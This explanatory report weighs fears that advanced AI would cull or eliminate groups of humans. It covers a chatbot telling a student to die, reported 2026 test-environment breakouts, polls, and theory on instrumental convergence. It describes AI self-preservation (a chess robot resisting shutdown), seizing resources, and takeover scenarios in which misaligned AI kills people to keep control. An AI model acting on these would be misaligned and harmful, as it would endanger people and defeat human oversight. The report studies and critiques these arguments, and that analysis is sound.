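# Would advanced AI cull humans? The case for and against fears that AI will eliminate groups of people

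## What people fear, and the argument behind it

Some people fear that advanced AI would cull humans once machines do nearly all the work. On this argument, people who can no longer earn a living, or never could, would become an expense, because they need food, housing and nursing but offer nothing that a machine could not supply more cheaply. Whoever is in charge by then, whether the AI itself or the people who own it, would decide to stop paying and get rid of them. The old, the disabled and the unemployed would go first, since they already depend on what others produce.

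In this report, advanced AI means an AI system that outperforms humans at most economically and militarily useful work. Capability means what a system can do, as distinct from what it aims to do. People who fear a cull often conflate the two, assuming that a machine capable enough to do without people would therefore want to get rid of them.

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the term "useless class" for people who are unemployable because machines can do everything they could do, and do it better. He thought a rich automated economy could probably feed them, and worried about what would keep them occupied. He did not predict that anyone would kill them. People who fear a cull add that claim to his idea, and it needs an argument.

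### What feeds the fear

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults when it returned a message addressed to him alone: "You are a waste of time and resources. You are a burden on society." The message ended with a request that he die. CBS News printed the whole text and Google's reply in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Google called the message an example of the nonsensical responses that large language models (programs that write by continuing patterns learnt from human text) sometimes give. It said the message broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent others like it.

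The story understandably stuck, because its subject was old people and the message contained words that people use to express this fear, "waste", "resources" and "burden". But it is weak evidence about an AI's goals. The chatbot insulted the student, not the old people he was asking about, and nothing in the report suggests that it was pursuing a plan. Some Reddit users suspected that someone had manipulated the program into the reply. Reddy denied provoking it, and Google did not answer CBS News' questions about whether such manipulation is possible. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, classifies the case as toxic content and the intent as "unintentional", though a program, not an editor, assigned those labels. Reddy worried about a more practical danger, that someone who was alone and already thinking of self-harm might have acted on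 the message.

The alarm of September 2026 was far larger. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that they were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His most widely shared claim was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making an AI's goals match what people intend), agreed in public and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic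 Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Hubinger also wrote that current models are not an extinction threat, and that Coxon told CNN the same, but these qualifications got less attention.

In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" that helps the companies recruit. Coxon himself admitted that he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", which weakens his warning but doesn't refute it.

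Coxon and Hubinger warned of the death of everyone. The September alarm has made it easier to believe that AI might kill people, but it doesn't support the idea that AI would choose its victims by their usefulness.

### What the polls measured

Several pollsters surveyed Americans within weeks of Coxon's resignation, so their figures reflect an anxious moment. The most recent of these polls, by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), surveyed 2,545 US adults between 9 and 13 October, with a margin of error of two points for the full sample. ABC News reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) that 33% of respondents saw a high risk of the growth of AI causing human extinction, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

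Other wordings gave very different numbers. When the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the same poll 22% saw a very small risk or none, and 26% considered the AI leaders' warnings a marketing stunt. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

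The share of Americans who fear that AI will wipe out humanity depends on the question asked. About 17% think it nearly certain, 33% see a high risk, 63% see at least a moderate risk, and 73% are concerned that it could happen. People can be concerned about something they think very unlikely. The 33% is probably the most useful single figure, because those respondents had to call the risk high.

The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, the share barely changed over the same period, going from 45% to 44%.

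Quinnipiac University also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater worry for 52% of respondents, and AI agents for 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to do it.

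These survival questions are all about humanity as a whole. They don't distinguish respondents who expect AI to kill everyone from those who expect it to kill some groups, such as pensioners, and spare others, such as programmers, so they don't measure the fear of culling. The October poll's closest figures are those on jobs and extinction. People who fear a cull believe that losing jobs to AI will lead to death for at least some people, but the poll's two questions don't cover that link.

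### Culling, omnicide and neglect

When applied to people, the farming term "culling" means killing selected members of a population because the selector judges them not worth keeping. An army that massacres its enemies is not culling them in this sense, because it kills them as threats rather than as burdens.

Omnicide is the killing of all or almost all humans, without selection. In a cull, being useful would be a protection, so a surgeon would be safer than a retired bus driver, but an omnicide would kill both. Advice to "stay relevant" in an automated economy therefore makes some sense only if the danger is a cull.

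Elimination by neglect means that people in a group die because their income, care or protection is withdrawn, although nobody decided to kill them. Suppose a government automates its disability payments, the program wrongly cuts off thousands of people, and no office has the staff to hear their appeals. Some of them die. Their families may see little difference between this and deliberate killing, but the difference affects how such deaths can be prevented. Because no official meant to kill anyone, persuading officials not to kill would not have saved these people, but a working appeals office would have.

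A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. It need not be malicious, since an AI with a badly specified goal may harm people because they are in the way. An AI that is aligned with its owner can still be dangerous to other people, because it would help an owner who wanted to kill them.

### Who would intend the deaths

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, classify any possible omnicide involving AI by who, if anyone, intends to kill. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists five categories in order: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, the AI itself, and no one. A case that fits several categories goes into the earliest. The paper includes a story for each category and presents these stories as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts.

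In the story about states, governments hard-code "red lines" into fleets of military drones, one automated reprisal sets off another, and the war escalates beyond the control of the people who started it. In the story about an institution, a robotics company at war with governments vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen. In the story about individuals, people who want to end humanity rehearse the attack in simulated worlds until it works. In the story about AI, machines that already run the economy build an economy that doesn't need humans, then harvest living things, including people, as fuel and building material.

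The story of an unintentional omnicide comes closest to the fear of becoming a cost. Robots overtake people at almost every paid task and become the main producers and consumers. Humans become a minority of customers and then of voters. Solar panels come to earn more than crops on the same land, so farmland goes to the machines, food runs short and most people starve. Some people turn to violent protest, and machines kill them "as pests", which is surely intentional killing on a small scale, even though the omnicide as a whole counts as unintentional.

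Critch and Tsimerman built their scheme for the death of nearly everyone, but the question of who intends the deaths also applies when only some people die. If someone sets out to kill only part of the population and nearly everyone dies as a result, Critch and Tsimerman class the whole event as intentional, following the legal doctrine of transferred intent. That would include a cull that spread out of control.

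For the fear of culling, the scheme reduces to three possibilities. An AI may kill in pursuit of its own goals. People may use AI to kill, whether they run a state, a company or a small conspiracy. The writer Peter Frase uses the term exterminism for one such case, in which an elite kills the people whose labour automation has replaced. Or institutions may cause deaths that nobody in them wants. None of the five stories includes a person or AI that ranks people by their worth or singles out the old and the disabled. The vaccinated employees survive longest because of whom they work for, and in the starving world the owners of robots keep some economic standing. Selection by worth is still possible, but the best-known catalogue of the ways AI might kill everyone cannot be cited as support for the fear of a cull.

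### The argument in five premises

Stated as an argument, the fear of a deliberate cull needs all of the following:

1. Someone, whether a machine, a person or an organisation, has the power to kill people at scale.
2. That agent has a motive that human deaths serve.
3. It selects its victims by group or by usefulness.
4. Killing them costs it less than keeping them, ignoring them or trading with them.
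5. Nothing restrains it, neither law nor rivals nor its own scruples.

The conclusion cannot be more probable than the least probable premise. If each premise had an even chance of being true given the earlier ones, the probability that all five are true would be one half to the fifth power, or about 3%. That figure is not a forecast, because multiplying made-up numbers can make almost anything look unlikely, and these premises tend to be true or false together. For example, a regime that already despises a group has both a motive and a target, and an agent with enough power may be able to remove whatever restrains it.

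Removing a premise from the argument doesn't always remove the danger. Without the premise that AI would select which people to kill, it becomes an argument that AI would kill everyone. Without the premise that AI would have a motive to kill, people could still die of neglect. In that case, comparing the effort of killing people with the effort of ignoring them no longer compares a harmful option with a harmless one, because ignoring them is what kills them.

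An AI's capability bears directly only on its power to kill, and capability alone is not enough to give it that power. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, argues in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that the famous thought experiment of an AI turning the planet into paperclips "confuses intelligence with power", because the factories would need planning permission and somebody would block the bulldozers. Coxon predicted that coming systems will "acquire real power and resources", which, if true, answers Walsh. But that is a further claim, beyond the claim that they will be clever. A government with an army doesn't need to acquire this power, since it can already kill at scale.

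An AI could know how to kill people without wanting to. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that people imagine AI rising against them because they credit it with human emotions and drives that machines lack. He also allows that an unfeeling system that rewrites its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies towards self-preservation. That is a serious possibility, but how serious depends on an assumption about what the system competes for, which we could not learn by measuring its intelligence.

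Being able to select people to kill does not give an AI a reason to do it. A capable system with access to the records could quickly rank a whole country by age, health and income, but the ranking would contain no instruction to kill the people at the bottom. The standard for judging whose lives are worth more would have to come from an owner, a law, or perhaps the human writing a model learns from. This is why researchers have tried to infer from models' choices how much weight those choices give to some lives relative to others.

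More capable AI makes killing people cheaper, but it also makes food, medicine and nursing cheaper. If a country spends a tenth of its output on its dependants, and automation multiplies output by ten while their needs stay the same, their share falls to a hundredth. This holds only if nothing the dependants need becomes scarce. In Critch and Tsimerman's starvation story, farmland becomes scarce because machines can use it more profitably.

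Whether an AI can be restrained depends on how capable it is compared with everyone who might stop it. An advanced AI would be hard to stop if it were the only one, but if it had many equals, some of them working for courts, police forces and rival states, it might be no freer to kill than a well-armed criminal is today.

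## Four ways in which people could be treated as resources

People who fear a cull often say that a machine would see humans as resources, or as a waste of resources. This could mean four different things, each of which would put different people in danger. An AI or its owner might want people's bodies or the land they live on, might want their work, might be paying for their upkeep, or might face their resistance.

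| How people count | What the agent gains by killing | Who is in most danger |
|---|---|---|
| As material, or as occupants of useful land | The material or the land | Everyone there |
| As a workforce | A more productive stock | The least productive |
| As a cost | Savings on food, housing and care | The most dependent |
| As an obstacle or threat | Safety from resistance | Those best able to resist, such as soldiers and engineers |

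This division is an inference from the cases below, not an established classification, and one agent could treat people in several of these ways at once. The fear of a cull combines two of them, since it assumes that AI would pick out the least productive people, as an owner managing a workforce might, and would want to save money, as a payer might.

### Habitat and ants

A builder who pours a foundation over an ants' nest kills the ants because they live where he is building. He doesn't consider whether the queen is worth more than the foragers, and an ant that worked twice as hard would die with the rest. Builders have no reason to count these deaths, so there are no figures for them.

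In 1915 Americans used about 93 million acres of cropland, roughly the area of Montana, to feed horses and mules, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*, an economic history of the tractor (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Wild animals had lived on this land before farmers cleared it to grow oats and hay, and the farmers had no more use for a healthy deer than for a lame one. Some animals survived the loss of habitat because they were lucky or could move away or live among the fields, not because anyone had judged them worth keeping.

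The same would presumably go for people. If an AI wanted a valley for power stations, it would endanger whoever lived there, and if it wanted the whole surface of the Earth, it would endanger everyone. The claim that human bodies are made of usable atoms implies that the same people would be in danger.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives three main reasons why people might die if misaligned AIs seized power, none of which involves sorting people by usefulness. Killing people could help the AIs to win or keep control. The AIs' industry could expand until it boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for energy and material, killing people as a by-product. Or the AIs could actively want people dead, though the notes describe this as unlikely to account for many of the deaths.

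### Male chicks in the egg industry

The egg industry is the clearest case of a true cull of a managed stock. Hatcheries shred or gas male chicks within hours of hatching because, as University of Copenhagen's *Researcher* (2024) explains, the males lay no eggs and aren't worth raising for meat. Faunalytics, a non-profit that does research for animal advocates, estimated that hatcheries killed 7.83 billion male chicks in 2024, up about 11% from 2019. It based this on the number of laying hens in 176 countries, assuming that hatcheries kill about 91 males a year for every 100 hens. For the United States, this method gives about 340 million, while official hatchery data imply about 320 million, so the overall estimate may be slightly high but is unlikely to be far wrong.

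An egg hatchery involves nearly everything that people fear from a cull. The owner keeps a stock for what it produces and kills a whole category of animals, the male chicks, because they produce nothing. But he sorts the chicks only because he wants the hens, and if he had no use for eggs, he would have no reason to tell males from females.

Hatcheries can also avoid the killing by using in-ovo sexing, which identifies an embryo's sex inside the egg so that males never hatch. Faunalytics puts the added cost at under one cent per egg. Innovate Animal Ag's *In-Ovo Sexing* estimates that by June 2026 this method had produced about 130 million of the European Union's roughly 340 million hens. Bans on chick killing in several countries helped it spread. Austria's ban, which Our World in Data (2026) traces to section 6(2a) of the Animal Welfare Act, makes an exception for chicks used as feed, so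 hatcheries there may still kill chicks that are useful as material.

### How America lost its working horses

People made redundant by machines are often compared to horses. A review of Peter Frase's *Four Futures*, the book that sets out exterminism, likens getting rid of unneeded workers to reducing the horse population once nobody needed horses. How well the comparison supports the fear of a cull depends on how the horses disappeared.

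The people who used horses certainly thought of them as costs. The American Museum of Natural History's *In The City* describes experts who weighed a horse's feed, shelter and veterinary bills against the freight it moved or the grain it milled. Those bills were large. Chicago had perhaps 100,000 horses and 1.7 million people in 1900, and the horses needed about as much food as the people did, according to Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business*. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, whether or not it worked. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that farm horses and mules ate the produce of about 22% of the cropland Americans harvested between 1880 and 1920.

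Cars, lorries and tractors then replaced them. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, when farmers had more than 4.5 million tractors.

Most of the decline seems to have happened because too few foals were born. The US Department of Agriculture's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) attributed the falling value of horses to the enormous increase in motor vehicles, and breeders watched horse prices closely. Olmstead and Rhode found that when the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one fell by 10% and stayed there, the share of colts in the herd fell by roughly 7 to 9%. In six important breeding states, the number of registered studs in the mid-1920s was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier. By 1931, according to a Department of Agriculture yearbook that Olmstead and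 Rhode cite, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to keep the number of horses steady.

That left a shortage of about 650,000 animals a year. Between 1918 and 1960 the herd shrank by an average of about 560,000 a year, so a shortage of that size could account for the whole decline. This estimate is rough because it applies one year's shortage to four decades, but the animals' ages also support the explanation. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper report from the 1920s, put 43% of farm horses at ten years or older. The average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. If farmers had got rid of their horses mainly by killing the old ones, the herd would have become younger.

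Some horses did go to slaughter. The Long Riders Guild Academic Foundation describes a dealer named Chappel, who sent more than 117,000 American animals to the First World War. When the war ended, he had horses but no market for them, and he turned to selling them as food. The yearbook's figure of 1.3 million colts also allowed for the normal number of deaths, some of which probably took place in slaughterhouses, as they had before the tractor. So the decline involved slaughter as well as less breeding, which appears to have been the main cause. We can't work out from breeding figures how many horses were slaughtered.

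A horse's quality did little to protect it. Breeders had spent decades making farm horses heavier and stronger, and a stallion cost about five times as much as a gelding, yet breeding stallions were among the first animals owners gave up. Individual ability still mattered for a time. In 1940, nearly a fifth of American farms had both tractors and draft animals because the machines couldn't yet do every job. People could go through a similar period, in which employers value those who can still do what AI cannot.

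In 1999 the United States had about 5.3 million horses and other equines, and their owners kept almost all of them for recreation. These animals were alive because people liked having them around, not because of what they produced.

The comparison with horses is a weaker forecast for humans than it sounds. The horse population shrank mainly because breeders bred fewer horses. If the human population shrank in the same way, people would have fewer children and nobody would be killed. Fewer births would also do little for a ruler who wanted to save money on pensioners quickly, because the pensioners are already alive and he would have to kill them, as Chappel killed horses.

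### When no human is productive

In *Foundations of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright argues that exploiters live off the effort of the people they exploit and so need them alive, whereas an oppressor who only wants to exclude people from a resource doesn't need them.

Wright gives the example of European settlers, who took land from the indigenous people in both South Africa and North America. In South Africa the settlers also depended on indigenous people's labour, first on farms and later in mines. In North America they did not, so they could pursue a strategy of genocide when Native Americans resisted losing their land. Wright recalls the nineteenth-century American saying that the only good Indian was a dead one, and points out that nobody has coined such a saying about workers, since employers may want workers to be obedient but don't want them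 dead.

Wright's contrast supports part of the fear, though two countries that differed in many other ways are thin evidence for a general law. People whose work nobody needs lose a protection that even badly exploited workers have, along with the power that comes from being able to withhold their work. But even the most capable workers lose this protection. A settler who wanted only the land, for example, had no reason to spare the strongest farmhand on it.

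Wright doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows that culling people by productivity makes sense only for an owner who still needs productive people. Suppose that an AI produces 10,000 units of goods for every person alive, while a worker produces 1 and a pensioner 0. The difference between the worker and the pensioner is 0.01% of the AI's output per person. If the AI instead produced 10,000 units in total, in a country with 50 million workers, the workers would still produce almost all the goods.

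An agent that counts every unit would still want one more, even if it adds only a small percentage to the total. The question is whether the AI gains anything by keeping the worker. Suppose the food, land and energy that keep one person alive would yield 5 units if the AI used them instead. The AI then loses 4 units on balance by keeping the worker, who produces 1, and 5 units by keeping the pensioner, who produces none. If it keeps only people who produce at least as much as it could with the same resources, it gets rid of both. If it accepts a loss of 5 units per person, it keeps both. It would kill the pensioner and spare the worker only if it were willing to lose 4 units but not 5, and it is hard to see why anyone would draw the line exactly there. Retraining wouldn't change much either, since the AI would still lose 3 units by keeping a worker who doubled her output.

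If there were no such machines, and the same food, land and energy would yield only half a unit without the worker, her owner would gain half a unit by keeping her and lose half a unit by keeping the pensioner. An owner who cared only about output would then have a reason to separate them, just as a hatchery separates the hens from the males. The figures are invented and the conclusion is an inference, but it doesn't depend on the exact values. As long as the AI can get much more out of a person's upkeep than any person can, it would learn almost nothing about whom to keep by ranking people by their output.

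This undermines the idea that a superior machine would eliminate the less useful humans, but it offers no reassurance if the AI decides to eliminate both people.

### Differences in upkeep and in threat

Someone who fears a cull can reply that people differ in upkeep as well as output. The sum above uses the same upkeep for everyone, but a healthy adult needs food and somewhere to live, while a person with advanced dementia may need nursing day and night. Suppose a patient's care takes resources worth 30 units. An agent that tolerates a loss of 10 units per person would then keep the worker and the healthy pensioner, and kill the patient. Differences in upkeep could therefore lead to a cull even after differences in output stopped mattering.

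This is a good reply, but it changes who the victims would be. An unemployed bricklayer in good health costs no more to keep alive than an employed one, while a lawyer on dialysis costs more than either, even though she still works. If an AI selected people by the cost of keeping them alive, it would endanger sick and severely disabled people of any age, but people who were merely old or unemployed would be in little more danger than anyone else.

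A saving doesn't have to be large to motivate killing if the killer gives no weight at all to the victims' lives. Hatcheries kill billions of chicks a year, although the alternative would add less than a cent to the price of an egg. An AI or an owner without rivals would be under less pressure to save than hatcheries, which compete on price. But either might still kill people to save 30 units each, even if the AI produced 10,000 for every person.

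It also matters who pays for pensions. A government that provides them may want to be rid of the expense, and so may the owners of the machines if the government taxes them to cover it. An AI that had seized power would owe nobody a pension and could stop the payments, which would be elimination by neglect rather than a cull.

If an agent killed people because they were a threat, the most capable people would be in the most danger. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that taking humans apart for spare parts would be easier than monitoring all of them for attempts to build a competing superintelligence ("Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"). Redwood Research thinks that an AI without complete control might improve its chances of keeping power by killing most people, although it might spare some to keep human allies for a while.

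Neither source ranks the victims, but a ranking is easy to infer. Programmers who could build a rival AI would come first, along with soldiers and the engineers who could cut the rogue AI's power. A retired bus driver would be near the bottom, though the skills people now learn to stay employable could move them up the list. How much a low rank would protect the bus driver depends on the weapon. Redwood Research mentions a pandemic as one way a rogue AI might kill on a large scale, and a virus could infect him even though he posed no threat to the AI. If it were like many respiratory diseases, it would be more likely to kill him than the engineer, because he is older.

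## Does intelligence bring a motive to kill?

The builder, the settler and the hatchery owner each killed to get something they wanted. An AI would also need a goal before it had a reason to kill people. Those who expect a highly intelligent AI to have such a reason argue that it could have almost any goal, and that taking the resources people need to live would help it achieve most of them. They don't claim that intelligence makes machines cruel.

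### Clever machines with stupid goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave both claims their current names. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants only to calculate more decimal places of pi.

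Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine could devote itself to a goal we would find stupid, such as counting sand, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for instance by moving his dental appointments to Tuesdays. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

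The thesis counts against one version of the fear of a cull, in which a superior mind would see that the weak don't deserve to be supported. People who expect this make the same mistake as people who expect such a mind to be wise and kind, because both infer a goal from a level of intelligence.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that a murderous AI is likely. Bostrom added that an AI that cares only about calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. He wrote this before companies began training AIs on enormous amounts of human writing, and that training may have changed which goals are easy to produce.

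### Why a chess robot would resist being switched off

The second claim is that very different goals call for the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot takes whichever actions it expects to lead to the most chess. It has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more games, and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because its future self would then stop working towards chess. It also has a reason to break into other machines, because more computing power would improve its play. Omohundro expected the robot to behave like "a human sociopath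 obsessed with playing chess", even though nobody gave it a fear of death or a love of power.

Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. He listed five that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without feeling one, as most people do when they file a tax return.

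Acquiring resources is the motive most relevant to killing. Even an AI with a modest goal could keep acquiring them. Bostrom describes an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if acquiring resources had no downside for the AI and it had no better use for them, it would never have a reason to stop.

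Bostrom concludes that an AI calculating pi would in many situations have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats if it could. He notes that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. The AI might cooperate with people for years, but it would turn on them once it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them than by cooperating.

In this argument, the motive to kill comes from a goal the AI already has, and intelligence helps the AI notice that killing would serve that goal. The AI must also care little or not at all about people for their own sake, and be powerful enough for killing to be its best option. Bostrom himself says that an AI may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks easy ways to gather and use resources, or if it faces equally powerful rivals.

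### The atoms argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of this view, wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else" (Yudkowsky, 2008). In a later exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan published (Caplan, 2016), Yudkowsky restated the point in terms of opportunity cost. If an AI that makes paperclips leaves you alive, it gives up the paperclips it could have made from you. Caplan, a sceptic, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

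Taken literally, the argument about atoms is rather weak. Eight billion people at 50 kilograms each weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth, so an AI that wanted matter would find almost all of it elsewhere. The argument is stronger if it covers everything people depend on, including land, sunlight and the energy stored in plants and animals, which *But why would the AI kill us?* also mentions. An AI that took those would kill people even if it had no use for their bodies.

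The best-known recent version of this argument is *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025). Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superhuman AI. Bostrom had argued that an AI could have goals that are bad for people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it very probably will, because developers train AIs instead of choosing their goals directly, and training can produce preferences that nobody intended. *Book review*, a blog post on the book, summarises their comparison with ice cream. Evolution shaped our appetites to keep us healthy, but we ended up liking ice cream, which does little for our health. Similarly, training might give an AI goals that its developers never thought of.

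Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". His co-author, Yudkowsky, expects attempts to prevent this to fail. According to a review of their book in Lawfare, he wrote in 2022 that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem of alignment, "or even try very hard".

The ice cream comparison supports the claim that training can miss its target, but not that it will miss so badly that the AI cares nothing for people. Evolution also made most parents love their children. If training instilled concern for people as reliably, an AI could have many strange tastes and still not want anyone dead. The prediction in the book's title depends on training failing to instill that concern, and the comparison can't show how likely that is.

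### A mathematical model of the argument

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to prove part of the argument. In their model, a single agent acts on a world that consists of several regions, and humans live in one of them. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent gives the final state of each region a score and adds up the scores:

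U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent then follows whichever possible plan has the highest total score. It is indifferent to the human region if it would give that region the same score whatever happened there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources in a region and returns whatever it borrows, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose a cheap lunch in the human region would let an indifferent agent achieve a higher total in the other regions than it could without any resources from the human region. Then every optimal plan for that agent takes resources from the human region.

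An agent that cares a little about people would still take their resources. Suppose it could score 100 elsewhere without those resources and 130 with them, while what happens to the humans could change its score by at most 10. The gain of 30 is larger than 10, so it takes the resources. If what happens to the humans could change its score by 40, the theorem would no longer apply, and the agent might leave them alone.

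An agent can take resources from a region without killing the people in it. One that put solar panels in an empty desert would satisfy the theorem, and so would one that traded with a region's inhabitants. Two earlier critics, J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, expected powerful AIs to behave well because trade and cooperation are useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent would trade only while it gained more from trade than from force. They concede that trade may well be its best option as long as it isn't much more powerful than humanity.

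Their example, the Bit Universe, shows how taking resources can lead to total destruction. Each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, ruining it permanently, to gain one unit of energy, which it can spend to flip another bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose the human region has four bits, another region has four 0s, and the agent cares only about the second. If it leaves the humans alone, it must burn two of the 0s to flip the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all four human bits, it can flip all four 0s, and it scores 4.

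Even an agent that cared about the human region would interfere with it. It would turn the bits there into 1s or burn them, leaving at most a single 0. If people could live only with the pattern 0110, they would be no better off with an AI that valued 1s. To be safe, they would need an AI that valued that pattern.

The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the agent must always be able to find a use for more energy. If every bit outside the human region were already 1, it would have no such use and could just as well leave the humans alone. Second, people's resistance must take little energy to overcome. If they defended themselves so well that burning one of their bits took two units of energy, the agent would lose energy by doing it. Third, the agent must choose the best possible plan, which would be hard for any real machine.

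Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real AIs couldn't find the best plan in this way and would have to rely on approximations. They also note that their agent is separate from the world it acts on, which makes it awkward to represent someone switching it off, and that the model includes rivals only if the agent can predict what they will do. So the model shows that an AI has a reason to take what people have, not that it would kill them, and only if it is a near-perfect maximiser, cares little about people and can easily take what they have.

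They think the last of these conditions would probably hold, because the Earth is rich in energy. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or roughly three kilowatt-hours, and the living matter on it stores about ten times as much. Those figures show that the AI would gain something from clearing the land, but not that it would gain more than it would lose by sparing the people there.

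### Where philosophers and scientists disagree

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker hold that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. In their view, humans want power because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and an AI has no such ancestors.

Bostrom accepts most of this. He repeats Yudkowsky's joke about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed alien monsters carrying off women, as if a giant insect would find them attractive. LeCun and Pinker give a good reason not to expect hatred or ambition in an AI. But an AI could still take our farmland without either, just as the chess robot could resist being switched off without an urge to survive.

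Their objection counts more strongly against the fear of a cull. Bostrom mentions resentment of free-riders as a motive one might expect in an intelligent species that evolved to live in groups, and says an artificial mind need not have it. Such resentment would be surprising in a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi. It is very close to what people fear when they imagine an AI that sees a pensioner as a burden.

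*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the usual scenarios wrongly imagine an AI with one overriding goal, whereas living things have many inconsistent goals, which helps them to adapt. It adds that developers train AIs on texts that express many different human goals and values. An AI that took on many of these values would be quite unlike the agent in the Bit Universe, which is reassuring. But those texts also include a good deal of contempt for the old and the poor, so the argument does more to ease the fear that AI would kill everyone than the fear that it would cull particular groups.

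Other critics accept that some means are useful for many goals but doubt that this predicts much. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the usual claim to mean that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to pursue the means in question. If 55% of possible goals favoured seizing a power station and 45% favoured leaving it alone, the claim would be true, but it would only weakly predict that an agent would seize one. The paper finds some truth in the idea that most agents would pursue power but concludes that the idea may be of limited use for prediction.

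The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports, he found that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards certain choices without guaranteeing that it will make them. *The Veto Variable* replies that at least one case doesn't depend on this bias. If a goal requires an AI to keep running until a certain date, switching it off earlier makes it do worse by definition. This is a fair reply about shutdown, but it doesn't extend to resources. An AI can need to keep running without needing the whole planet, and it could avoid being switched off in many ways that kill nobody, such as persuading its owner that it is useful.

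*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most of us sometimes pursue money and other forms of power without endangering humanity. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AIs would pursue so much power that they would permanently disempower everyone else if they succeeded. Bostrom tries to show this with his AI with its 32 paperclips, but the argument works only for an AI that keeps going for the tiniest improvement. Few people behave like that, and nobody has shown that trained AIs must.

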